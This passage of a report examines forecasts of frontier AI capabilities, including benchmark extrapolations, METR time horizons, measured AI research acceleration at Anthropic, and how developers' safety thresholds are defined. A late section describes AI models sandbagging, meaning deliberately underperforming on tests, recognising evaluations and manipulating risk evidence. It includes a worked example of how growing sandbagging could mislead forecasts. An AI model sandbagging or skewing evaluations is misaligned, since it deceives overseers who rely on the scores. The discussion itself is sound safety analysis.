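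"Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities" compared six methods of predicting benchmark scores. Two fit a sigmoid directly from training compute or release date to the score. The other four first estimate a model's general ability from one of those inputs with a straight line, then predict the score from that ability with a sigmoid. They measure ability either by PC-1, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures most of the differences between models, or by Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. A model with a 100-point Elo lead wins about 64% of these comparisons.

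To test the methods, Pimpale and colleagues sorted 38 models by release date into four groups. They fitted each method to the oldest group and predicted the next, then fitted it to the oldest two and predicted the third, and so on. These are the typical errors for frontier models, in percentage points, over six benchmarks:

| Route to the score | From compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
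| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

They chose the route from release date through Elo, although it came second, because nearly every frontier model has an Elo rating, while many lack the scores needed for PC-1. The ranking is uncertain because each group contained few frontier models and some test periods lasted only two months, whereas the real forecast had to reach about eleven months ahead. Adding Elo reduced the error by 3 points when the input was release date but raised it by almost 8 when the input was compute, so much of the difference between methods may be noise.

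Scores also depend on *elicitation*, the effort people put into getting the best performance out of a model. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the team's own simple agent solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified, while the best public agent known to use the same model solved 62.2%. The team therefore forecast January 2026 scores of 54% for simple agents and 87% for highly tuned ones.

Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so the tuned forecast was about 6 points too high, less than the method's typical error in the backtest. The simple forecast was about 20 points too low. The same model scored about 74% on the SWE-bench team's own leaderboard for a minimal agent, although that agent isn't identical to the one Pimpale and colleagues built. The two forecasts implied that tuning would still add 33 points, but it added about 7. Developers had probably trained into their models much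 of what agent design used to add. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that reasoning models might make their forecasts too low.

Both figures were plug-in forecasts. The team gave distributions only for the dates when agents would reach a fixed score, which it calculated by resampling the data 10,000 times and refitting the curves. Its central estimate was that tuned agents would reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified in March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. On Cybench, it forecast that simple agents would score 55% and tuned agents 66% in January 2026, and that tuned agents would reach 90% around December.

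They forecast a RE-Bench score of 0.73 in January 2026 and a score of 1, which matches the experts, around December 2026. The 95% interval for the second date runs from August 2025 to May 2033. An interval of nearly eight years is of very little use to a developer, and it doesn't include the uncertainty about whether a sigmoid is the right curve. The central date still looks reasonable. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues found that public models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on coding and optimization tasks, though that isn't a RE-Bench score.

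### Waiting for an eight-hour time horizon

*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) reviews arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have produced a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August. METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, released that month, which is 1.8 doublings short. Greenblatt had treated the fast path as a serious possibility rather than a central forecast, so the shortfall is only mild evidence of a mistake.

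*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, made more definite predictions. A commenter in the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted that the scenario's trend implied a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August, but the record was 75%. Another commenter read its faster-than-exponential curve as predicting an 80% time horizon of four hours by the end of the year. GPT-5's was 25 minutes at the time.

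A more cautious forecast from the same period turned out slightly too slow. *AI and Biological Risk*, a post written after GPT-5's release, predicted that models would reach a time horizon of eight hours in April 2026. It used the simplest form of plug-in forecast, starting from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes and rounding the distance to eight hours up to two doublings of four months each. The post also quoted a forecasting platform where a handful of people gave a 69% chance of eight hours or more by August 2026. In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours.

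The plug-in date was about two months late, but METR had meanwhile revised its task suite and raised its estimate of GPT-5's horizon to 214 minutes. Starting from 214 minutes, the same four-month doubling time gives late December 2025, more than a month too early. Whether the forecast is too early or too late therefore depends on which estimate of GPT-5's horizon it starts from. Opus 4.6 also may not have crossed eight hours, since the lower end of METR's interval is 5.3 hours.

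The post's main question was when AI models will help experts develop new biological weapons. It used time horizons, which it called a very weak proxy, because it found little else to extrapolate. Even where a biology test exists, people may still treat a level of performance as hypothetical after models have reached it. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory troubleshooting, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. The Forecasting Research Institute had asked biologists for the annual risk of a human-caused biological catastrophe if AI matched a top team of experts on that test. Their median answer was 1.5%, up from 0.3% without that condition. The post argues that o3's score probably met it already. Developers can avoid this kind of mistake by testing their current models before forecasting future ones.

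### Cotra's forecast and a new set of tasks

Cotra's January 2026 forecast gave a median horizon of 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. The leading model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. By early March, after the estimate for Opus 4.6, Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, four of them reliably, and ten months of progress remained.

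A log-normal curve through Cotra's January percentiles gives about a 1% chance of more than 100 hours. If the March guess means a probability of at least 50%, that change took less than two months. A predictive probability should be a martingale, so it should rise from 1% to 50% or more at most 2% of the time. Either the January distribution was too narrow, or Cotra overreacted in March to one very noisy estimate.

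Based on METR's update of 20 November 2026, the January forecast seems more accurate so far than the March guess. Kinniment and colleagues reported 50% horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. That maximum is around the 58th percentile of the January distribution, while the March guess was nearly four times too high. The forecast was for the end of December, so another release could still change the result.

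Cotra's distribution also did better than the plug-in figure of just under 20 hours. The plug-in figure implied that models would not cross a 25-hour threshold in 2026, while Cotra's percentiles imply a chance of about 47%.

But METR had changed the tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, along with more open-ended work. Most of the human completion times in the new suite are estimates, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

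If Opus 4.6 really had a 12-hour horizon in February, nine months of doubling every 3.6 months would bring the frontier to about 68 hours by November, far above 27. Perhaps the old suite overstated Opus 4.6's ability. Starting instead from 5 hours 20 minutes, Barry's corrected estimate using only the private tasks, gives about 30 hours, close to what METR found. Or perhaps the new tasks are harder for their length than the old ones. The score for Cotra's January forecast changes a great deal with the choice of result:

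| Result used for scoring | Hours | Percentile of the January forecast |
|---|---|---|
| METR's new suite | 27 | 58th |
| Barry's corrected February estimate, extrapolated | 30 | 64th |
| "About a work week", as Faisal reports | 40 | 80th |
| METR's February estimate, extrapolated | 68 | 96th |

Errors in the human times could matter as much. Applying ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 to 27 hours in either direction gives a range of 12 to 62 hours, or roughly the 10th to the 94th percentile.

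This will keep happening to forecasts of time horizons. METR explained in its February 2026 progress report that most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less. Evaluators have to build longer tasks as models improve, so anyone who forecasts a horizon beyond the present suite is forecasting results on tasks that nobody has written yet. METR could remove much of the ambiguity by running the older models on the new tasks, which would show how much the change of suite altered their estimated horizons. Forecasters can also specify in advance which suite counts and what happens if METR replaces it.

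Cotra doubts that the scale will mean much beyond a few weeks of work. People routinely divide month-long projects among themselves, which they can rarely do with one-hour tasks. If AI models could reliably do 80-hour tasks, teams of them might handle projects of almost any length, and they might cross the one-year threshold soon after the one-month threshold. Cotra thinks this probably won't work fully, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough could itself take two months.

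Another complication is that some of METR's newest tasks have no automatic check. In one, models design an evaluation for METR's researchers to use. The staff found none of the designs useful, although Faisal reports that Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar", while every model a year earlier was clearly below it. A time horizon in hours captures little of this kind of progress, and two grades a year apart are too few to extrapolate a trend from.

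### A record on the Epoch index

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in November 2026, above the earlier trend, according to *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November. In September, Epoch had estimated that the best score was rising by about 14 points a year. Adding 14 points a year to GPT-5's score of 150 gives a forecast of about 168 for November 2026. The record was 6 points higher, so the frontier was five or six months ahead of that forecast.

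A difference of 6 points can't be judged large or small in absolute terms. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has equal units, as the Celsius scale does for temperature. The same error can look small on one scale and large on another. Stretching the scale doesn't change how many months early or late the result came, or where it fell among the forecast's percentiles, so either can be used to report the error. The plug-in line has no percentiles, so only the error in months is available here.

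The next forecast depends on whether the frontier made a single jump or started climbing faster. Mowshowitz (2026) acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, based on public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic's models jumped with Claude Mythos Preview, its restricted model of April 2026, and otherwise kept improving at the old rate. Including Anthropic's unreleased models makes that argument much harder to defend and suggests a rate about 1.9 times the old one. If the whole frontier sped up by the same factor, the index would be about 201 in November 2027, compared with 188 after a single jump. Outsiders usually can't see the internal results they would need to judge which to expect.

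The acceleration may also be limited to fewer domains than a single index would imply. Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers can train models on the tasks directly. Epoch found no acceleration on WeirdML, but it has only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably. A forecaster who predicts that models will cross a biology threshold sooner because the index accelerated is assuming that the acceleration applies to biology too.

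### A model that gave the outcome less than 4%

The AI Futures Project has the most elaborate forecasts of the group. Its model simulates how AI speeds up AI research, and each forecaster supplies probability distributions for the model's parameters. Averaging over these parameters gives a predictive distribution, but every simulation uses the same broad model structure.

In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, whose distribution was the most aggressive of these, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues conclude in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that it was already doing so. They rely mainly on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which Anthropic redacted much of the key evidence. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027,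 meaning AI so capable that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it. Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance of this happening before 2029.

The 1.7 figure is an estimate, not an evaluation result. METR judged that progress at Anthropic was about twice its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times unsurprising, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Raising 2 to the power 0.8 gives about 1.7, but raising 1.3 to the same power gives about 1.2. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, so the August forecast may not have been wrong if the lower figure is right.

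Lifland and colleagues revised the forecast in a way that resembles the Bayesian procedure described earlier. They kept the model and its parameter distributions but discarded every simulated future that didn't match a speed-up of 1.7 in November. In the remaining futures, the median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the dates became later, because those two values implied slower growth than in most of the futures that matched the November value alone.

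Conditioning of this kind is only as reliable as the model. When the observed outcome had a probability under 4%, the futures that match it come from the extremes of the parameter distributions, which forecasters have usually thought about least. A model with the wrong structure can also match the observed speed-up for the wrong reasons and then extrapolate it badly. Lifland and colleagues looked for errors in the parameters and the structure but reached no firm conclusion. They also ran several simpler extrapolations, which gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, all later than the February median. That range is probably a better guide to the uncertainty than any one of the dates.

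### Which way the errors lean

| Forecast | Kind | Forecast value | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*: SWE-bench Verified, August 2025 | Judgement | 85% | 75% | Too high |
| Pimpale and colleagues: tuned agents, January 2026 | Plug-in | 87% | 81% | Too high |
| Pimpale and colleagues: simple agents, January 2026 | Plug-in | 54% | About 74% | Too low |
| *AI and Biological Risk*: eight-hour horizon | Plug-in | April 2026 | February 2026 | Too slow |
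| Cotra, January: horizon at end of 2026 | Judgement | 24 hours | 27 hours so far | Slightly too low |
| Cotra, March: horizon at end of 2026 | Judgement | Over 100 hours | 27 hours so far | Too high |
| Epoch trend: index, November 2026 | Plug-in | About 168 | 174 | Too low |
| AI Futures Project: speed-up, November 2026 | Model-based distribution | Under 4% for 1.7 or more | About 1.7 | Too low |

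Five of the eight forecasts underestimated progress and three overestimated it. Eight coin tosses would split at least that unevenly nearly three-quarters of the time. The direction of the error seems to depend more on when a forecast was made than on any consistent bias. The boldest forecasts for 2025 were too high, and most forecasts for 2026, made after progress had fallen short of them, were too low. *AI 2027* fits this pattern. It was ahead of events in August 2025, but Lifland and colleagues estimate that the speed-up from AI is now five months ahead of the scenario.

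The comparisons above concern benchmarks and estimates of research speed. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated horizons with data on tasks that staff at OpenAI and Google gave to AI models. At 80% success, the real tasks were about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long. Even the forecasts that were too low in the table could therefore look far too high when compared with everyday work. Critics objected that some of the tasks may have been impossible. A threshold for dangerous capabilities should also presumably concern what a model can do for a determined user, not its average success in an office. Still, a developer needs to decide which of these outcomes its threshold refers to before it can learn from past errors.

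The eight forecasts are also far from independent, because they cover only about fifteen months, a few measures and a handful of companies. If any two of their errors had a correlation of 0.6, about the same as for the two models released together in the straight-line example, the eight forecasts would measure average bias only as precisely as 8/(1 + 7 × 0.6) ≈ 1.5 independent ones. Surprises are probably overrepresented too, because forecasters tend to write about predictions that went wrong, as in Cotra's March post and Lifland and colleagues' November post.

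Calibration is even harder to establish. Cotra's 60% interval was 15 to 40 hours, and the result of 27 hours falls inside it. However, a forecaster whose intervals were half as wide as they should be would also be right about a third of the time, so one success less than doubles the odds in favour of good calibration. Reaching odds of twenty to one would typically take about nineteen independent results. A question about the longest horizon at the end of the year resolves only once a year, and results from successive years aren't independent.

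## What safety policies and laws require to be forecast

No one can check a threshold forecast without knowing what would count as a crossing, and policies often leave this vague. A threshold may be a test score, a real-world ability such as helping a novice make a weapon, or a rate of progress. The methods described so far predict test scores. For the other two kinds of threshold, the forecaster also has to infer the ability or rate from those scores, and there is much less evidence about how well anyone can do that.

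### Scores, abilities and rates

Score thresholds suit forecasters best because anyone can check the result. Anthropic's first safety policy, in 2023, included something close to one, a test of autonomy based on tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. In October 2024 the company stopped relying on tests chosen in advance and instead asked its staff to argue that a model was far enough below each threshold. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that fixed tests might miss new risks or raise the alarm too early.

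Version 3.4 of that policy, in force since July 2026, mostly defines thresholds by real-world abilities. One threshold covers AI systems that could significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. A stricter one covers new weapons whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred specialists it would otherwise have to recruit. The comparison is with a world that has only the best AI of 2023.

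Nobody will run that experiment, so evaluators have to infer the answer from safer tests. A forecaster therefore has to predict both the test results and what they imply about the weapon.

Another threshold covers AI systems that could carry out sabotage leading to a later catastrophe. Whether a system crosses it depends on the system's ability, how much access it has and how heavily people rely on it. Anthropic makes many of the decisions about access and reliance itself, so it would also have to forecast its own behaviour.

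### How Anthropic defines a doubling

Anthropic treats its threshold for automated AI research as crossed if either of two conditions is met. The first is that its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second, "dramatic acceleration", is that the company observes or expects progress at double the earlier rate, automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

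The "earlier rate" is the higher of two figures, so the condition on speed is

r ≥ 2 × max(r₁, r₂)

where r is the rate that Anthropic observes or expects, r₁ is the fastest rate it has sustained over at least three model generations without significant help from AI, and r₂ is the rate it would expect now without that help. Nobody can observe r₂, because Anthropic's researchers do use AI. Suppose the old record is 15 index points a year, but extra spending on chips would by now have raised the rate to 18 even without AI. The company would then need 36 points a year to cross, instead of 30.

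Anthropic measures the doubling on a logarithmic scale. In its example, compute and the efficiency of training methods each triple in an ordinary year. This gives a ninefold rise in *effective compute*, the compute a developer would have needed to get the same result with the old methods. Doubling that rate would fit two years of progress into one, an 81-fold rise. An 18-fold rise would be only about 1.3 times the ordinary rate, since ln 18/ln 9 ≈ 1.3.

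Doubling the rate of AI progress requires far more than doubling researchers' output. If compute and better methods each contributed a factor of three a year before, and compute still does, methods must now contribute a factor of 27 (3³), which means improving three times as fast. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a range of two to three times, to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it. It assumes that discovering better methods depends equally on labour and on compute for experiments, so if the compute for experiments doesn't speed up as well, labour must speed up by the square of the required improvement, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises Cotra's rough estimate to ten times. Anthropic staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve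 times.

On the same assumptions, doubling labour would raise the overall rate of progress by only about 20%, so the two readings of "doubling" describe very different events. The policy's February 2026 wording, which referred to compressing two years of progress from 2018–2024 into one, allowed both. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it meant the rate of progress, not researchers' productivity. In July it revised the definition again to exclude a case in which AI greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it down, leaving the overall rate steady or falling.

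The baseline also changed. Version 3.4 doesn't mention 2018–2024 and refers to the fastest sustained rate, which could come from a later period. Ho and colleagues found a faster pace after April 2024. Compared with the earlier years, that pace would have been almost a doubling, even though AI was not yet contributing much to research. A forecast of when Anthropic will cross this threshold therefore needs to specify which version of the policy it uses.

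### Crossing a threshold by expectation

In August 2026, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its progress by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report was less definite, with a central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a factor above two plausible.

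METR, which saw the private version, calculated from one of its indicators that the factor was 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. Treating the estimate of 1.97 as the true value would give a plain "no" and hide how close the case was.

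METR's broader assessment came out on the same day, 5 November. For well-specified tasks, it estimated a rate about twice the historical one (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), using a baseline from March 2024 to October 2025. METR's staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time, and held around fifteen interviews. Anthropic justified its redactions by saying that the evidence could help other developers speed up.

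The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the ratio is 1.4. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

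Treating the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 as a probability distribution centred on 1.9 gives about a 40% chance that the ratio is at least 2. METR's overall judgement, centred on 2, gives about 50%. Under the policy, the total has to reach 2, but AI's own contribution (about 1.7 on METR's figures) does not, because automation only has to plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling.

Anthropic was meanwhile preparing to sell shares to the public, and its filings had to describe the risks to investors. On 2 November it warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 6 November Cotra, who had not worked on METR's assessment or seen the redacted parts, concluded from the public version that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. In the passage that Zinner quotes from *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 10 November, Anthropic says that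 it has now met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on its observations of current models.

A day earlier, in the test report for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had said that it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both statements can be true, because a rate describes a series of models, not a single model. But some of the policy's rules apply to individual models. For example, Anthropic must get an external review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that crosses this same threshold. It is unclear how that rule works when the company has crossed the threshold but its newest released model has not.

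It is reasonable to let expectations count, because benchmarks reveal faster research only after it has produced better models. Anthropic acknowledged in its 2 November filing that it had previously recognized a significant acceleration only afterwards. But outsiders can't score this forecast because, as Zinner points out, the filing doesn't identify the future models or state how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when. METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it could not share.

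### From scores to a ratio of slopes

A developer with an excellent predictive distribution for its next model's score still can't read the probability of a doubling directly from it, because the threshold is a ratio of two fitted slopes.

If the earlier rate was exactly 15 points a year, a measured rise of 15 points in six months puts the estimated ratio of the new rate to the earlier one at 2. If the error in each measured score has a standard deviation of 2 points, the 95% interval for that ratio is about 1.3 to 2.7. After a full year at the new pace, the interval narrows to about 1.6 to 2.4. Uncertainty about the earlier rate would widen both intervals.

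The analyst also has to choose when the faster period starts. When Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it estimated the acceleration on its index by placing the break at different models. A break at Opus 4.5 gave a ratio of 1.86. A break at Opus 4.6, released in February, gave 4.28 because the new slope then covered only about two months. The policy requires three model generations for the old rate but sets no minimum period for the new one.

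The shape of the trend is also uncertain. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a single jump with the Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also fit the data quite well. If the old slope was 15 points a year, that curve predicts a rise of about 24 points over the next year, while a steady slope 1.9 times the old one predicts about 28. The difference is not much larger than the measurement error in the example above. Averaging the two curves would give a sensible forecast of the score, but only the steeper one implies that progress is now close to double its old rate, and next year's score may not show which is right.

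Even a perfectly measured slope depends on the index's scale, because index points are not equal units of progress. If each recent point on AECI represented 10% more progress in effective compute than an older point, the ratio would rise from 1.9 to 2.1 and Anthropic would exceed the threshold.

Following Geisser's advice to predict results instead of parameters, a developer could define the threshold as a rise of at least 30 points within twelve months on a named version of the index. A predictive distribution for the score would then give the probability of crossing the threshold, and outsiders could check the outcome. The developer would still have to judge whether automation caused the rise, because that can't be determined from any score.

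### Triggers based on compute

Under its earlier policies, Anthropic used compute to decide when to test its models. The October 2024 version required a comprehensive reassessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, or after six months of accumulated post-training improvements. The time limit, previously three months, was needed because these improvements can make a model more capable without adding much to its training compute.

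Measuring effective compute requires a scaling law. With the power law from the start of this report and an exponent b of 0.05, a fourfold increase in compute removes about 7% of the loss above the floor. A developer that achieves the same reduction through better methods alone has made a fourfold gain in effective compute. If b were 0.04, the same reduction would be equal to a gain of about 5.7 times, and if b were 0.06, about 3.2 times. The trigger thus relied on a plug-in estimate of the exponent, although it was meant to determine only when to test a model, not whether the model was dangerous.

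The original policy also called for a sixfold buffer, so that tests would give a warning before a model gained the dangerous ability. At Anthropic's example rate of ninefold growth a year, a sixfold increase takes about ten months, which is enough time for the eight months of security work in the opening example. At double that rate, it takes about five months, which is too short for that work.

In practice, Anthropic couldn't establish the buffer. It acknowledged in 2024 that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to do so, and that its techniques could not give confident predictions of this kind. It replaced the requirement with "informal estimates" of how further scaling and research would affect performance. The company considered these estimates acceptable while abilities were improving fairly smoothly, but said it might later need quantitative predictions.

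Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no compute trigger. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and analyses individual models between reports if they are significantly more capable or pose significantly greater risks. A fixed schedule is easier to follow than a scaling law, but it doesn't adjust to the pace of progress. If progress became twice as fast, the six months between reports would bring as much of it as a year did before.

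The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. Because developers plan their own training runs, they can predict almost perfectly when a model will cross this threshold, but that prediction gives little information about what the model will be able to do.

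### What Anthropic is still committed to

Until February 2026, Anthropic had committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of its policy dropped that unilateral commitment. It separates the company's own plans from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace of development, and the world might be less safe.

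For automated research, the company plans ambitious security projects, complete logs of its critical development work, systematic tests of its models' alignment, and internal attacks on its safeguards that find more weaknesses than its bug-bounty participants do. The industry recommendations go much further, calling for a strong argument that even thieves backed by leading states, or the company's own chief executive, couldn't use the models to cause a catastrophe.

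Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. The first is when it has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is about to, can make that argument. Anthropic must then at least match those competitors' precautions.

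To apply the first promise, Anthropic has to forecast its competitors' progress as well as its own. Suppose two competitors each have an independent 30% chance of developing a highly capable model soon. The chance that neither will is 49%, which is too low to be clear evidence of that. The promise could therefore lapse even if Anthropic were certain that its own model would cross the threshold.

A crossing probability near 100% wouldn't by itself oblige Anthropic to stop, though the company could choose to. On 30 November 2026, it announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). To forecast that pause, an outsider would have needed to predict a decision by the company's leaders as well as a capability. Protections can also fail once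 in place. In its August risk report, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the European code

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and during development for a Critical one. For AI research, a model is High if it helps OpenAI's researchers, compared with 2024, as much as giving each of them a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. A model can reach Critical by producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months.

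A speed-up of about two, like the one METR estimated at Anthropic, would therefore be at Anthropic's threshold but well below OpenAI's Critical threshold. OpenAI's rate criterion also requires the acceleration to have already happened and lasted, which makes it easier to verify but means the warning would come late. OpenAI partly compensates with a separate criterion for Critical, which is a superhuman AI research scientist.

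The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" for abilities such as cyberattacks and AI research. It also uses lower alert thresholds on particular tests, which are meant to show that a model may reach a critical level before the next round of evaluations.

To set an alert threshold properly, a developer needs a predictive distribution for the improvement between evaluations. Suppose that a test score of 80 corresponds to the critical level, and that scores typically rise by 10 points between evaluations, with a standard deviation of 5. If a model scores just under an alert threshold of 60, the chance that the next model reaches 80 is about 2%. If the standard deviation is really 8, the chance is about 11%, and the developer would have to lower the threshold to 54 to bring it back to 2%. A forecast that used only the average rise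 would put the threshold at 70, and a model scoring just under that would have about a 50% chance of being followed by one that reaches the critical level.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring the forecasts this report covers. Developers can sign the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories set measurable risk tiers, based mainly on capabilities, and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They can give the estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. A single date read off a fitted curve would hardly satisfy the requirement to explain uncertainties. But the code doesn't prescribe a method or require anyone to score the estimates afterwards, so a signatory could comply with intervals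 that are much too narrow.

### From a score to an ability

To estimate the probability that a model will cross a real-world threshold, a forecaster can combine a forecast of its test score with a judgment of what that score implies about its real-world ability. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the next model will score above 80 on a biology test. Experts judge that a model scoring above 80 has a 50% chance of giving a novice dangerous help, and a model scoring below 80 has a 5% chance. The crossing probability is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.05, or about 19%. If the experts then learn that the test often misses real ability and raise the 5% to 20%, the crossing probability rises to 29%, although the score forecast hasn't changed. Forecasters can check the 30% with held-out tests, but they can check the experts' two probabilities only if someone measures the real-world ability.

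Weak elicitation is one reason a low score can mislead. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though it thought the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. If a model succeeds on 20% of attempts, someone who can recognize a working answer has an 89% chance of getting at least one from ten independent attempts. Anthropic's policy once required it to use 1% of compute on elicitation, but since 2024 it has asked evaluators to match the effort they expect from real adversaries. The newer standard is better in principle, but forecasters must also predict how hard adversaries will try.

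High scores also make forecasting harder. A test is *saturated* when the best models pass nearly everything, so it can no longer distinguish them. If a model passes 50 of 100 equally hard tasks, the 95% interval for its ability in a simple item response model is about 0.8 units wide, compared with about 3.4 units if it passes 98. The forecaster then knows only that the model is above the test's range, so its distance from the threshold is very uncertain.

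Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research had saturated by August 2026, according to ai.rud.is. SiliconANGLE reported that the company still judged itself below the threshold for automated research, but was less confident than before. In February, Anthropic had said that ruling out an earlier version of the threshold for Claude Opus 4.6 was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgements than it would like. Kinniment and colleagues also found in November that abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

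Developers can instead ask staff how much AI helps them, and Anthropic's February risk report used such a survey. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. It criticized the sample size and the questions' coarseness and framing, and noted from its own research that people struggle to give calibrated answers to such questions. METR also thought that the report had overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before fully automating it. The same caution applies to the reported twelvefold speed-up at Anthropic, even though it is close to Cotra's calculation.

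Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists two related limitations: this awareness may be more common than the company believes, and models may have stronger hidden abilities. A model could deliberately perform badly, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Anthropic's policy warns that once AI does much of the research behind a risk assessment, people will have to consider whether AI systems have manipulated the evidence.

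Sandbagging would be especially hard for a forecaster to detect if it grew with ability. Suppose models' true ability rises by 10 points a year, but sandbagging lowers each year's scores by 3 points more than the year before. Scores then rise by only 7 points a year. A forecaster who predicts that rise will do very well on held-out scores, and the intervals may have perfect coverage, but the threshold forecast will rely on scores that fall another 3 points behind true ability each year. Averaging over more curves wouldn't help, because every curve would be fitted to the same misleading scores.

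## Decision rules that are revised as new evaluations arrive

Whether a developer should act depends on how likely a model is to cross the threshold, what preparation costs, and how bad it would be to cross unprepared. Meteorologists combine the same three kinds of quantity in the *cost-loss model*, which they apply to decisions such as whether to evacuate a city before a possible hurricane.

### The cost-loss rule

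Suppose that preparing costs C whether or not the model crosses the threshold, and prevents all of the harm. Being unprepared costs L if the model crosses and nothing if it doesn't. If the crossing probability is p, the expected loss from not preparing is pL. Preparing is cheaper on average when C is less than pL, so the rule is

prepare if p > C/L

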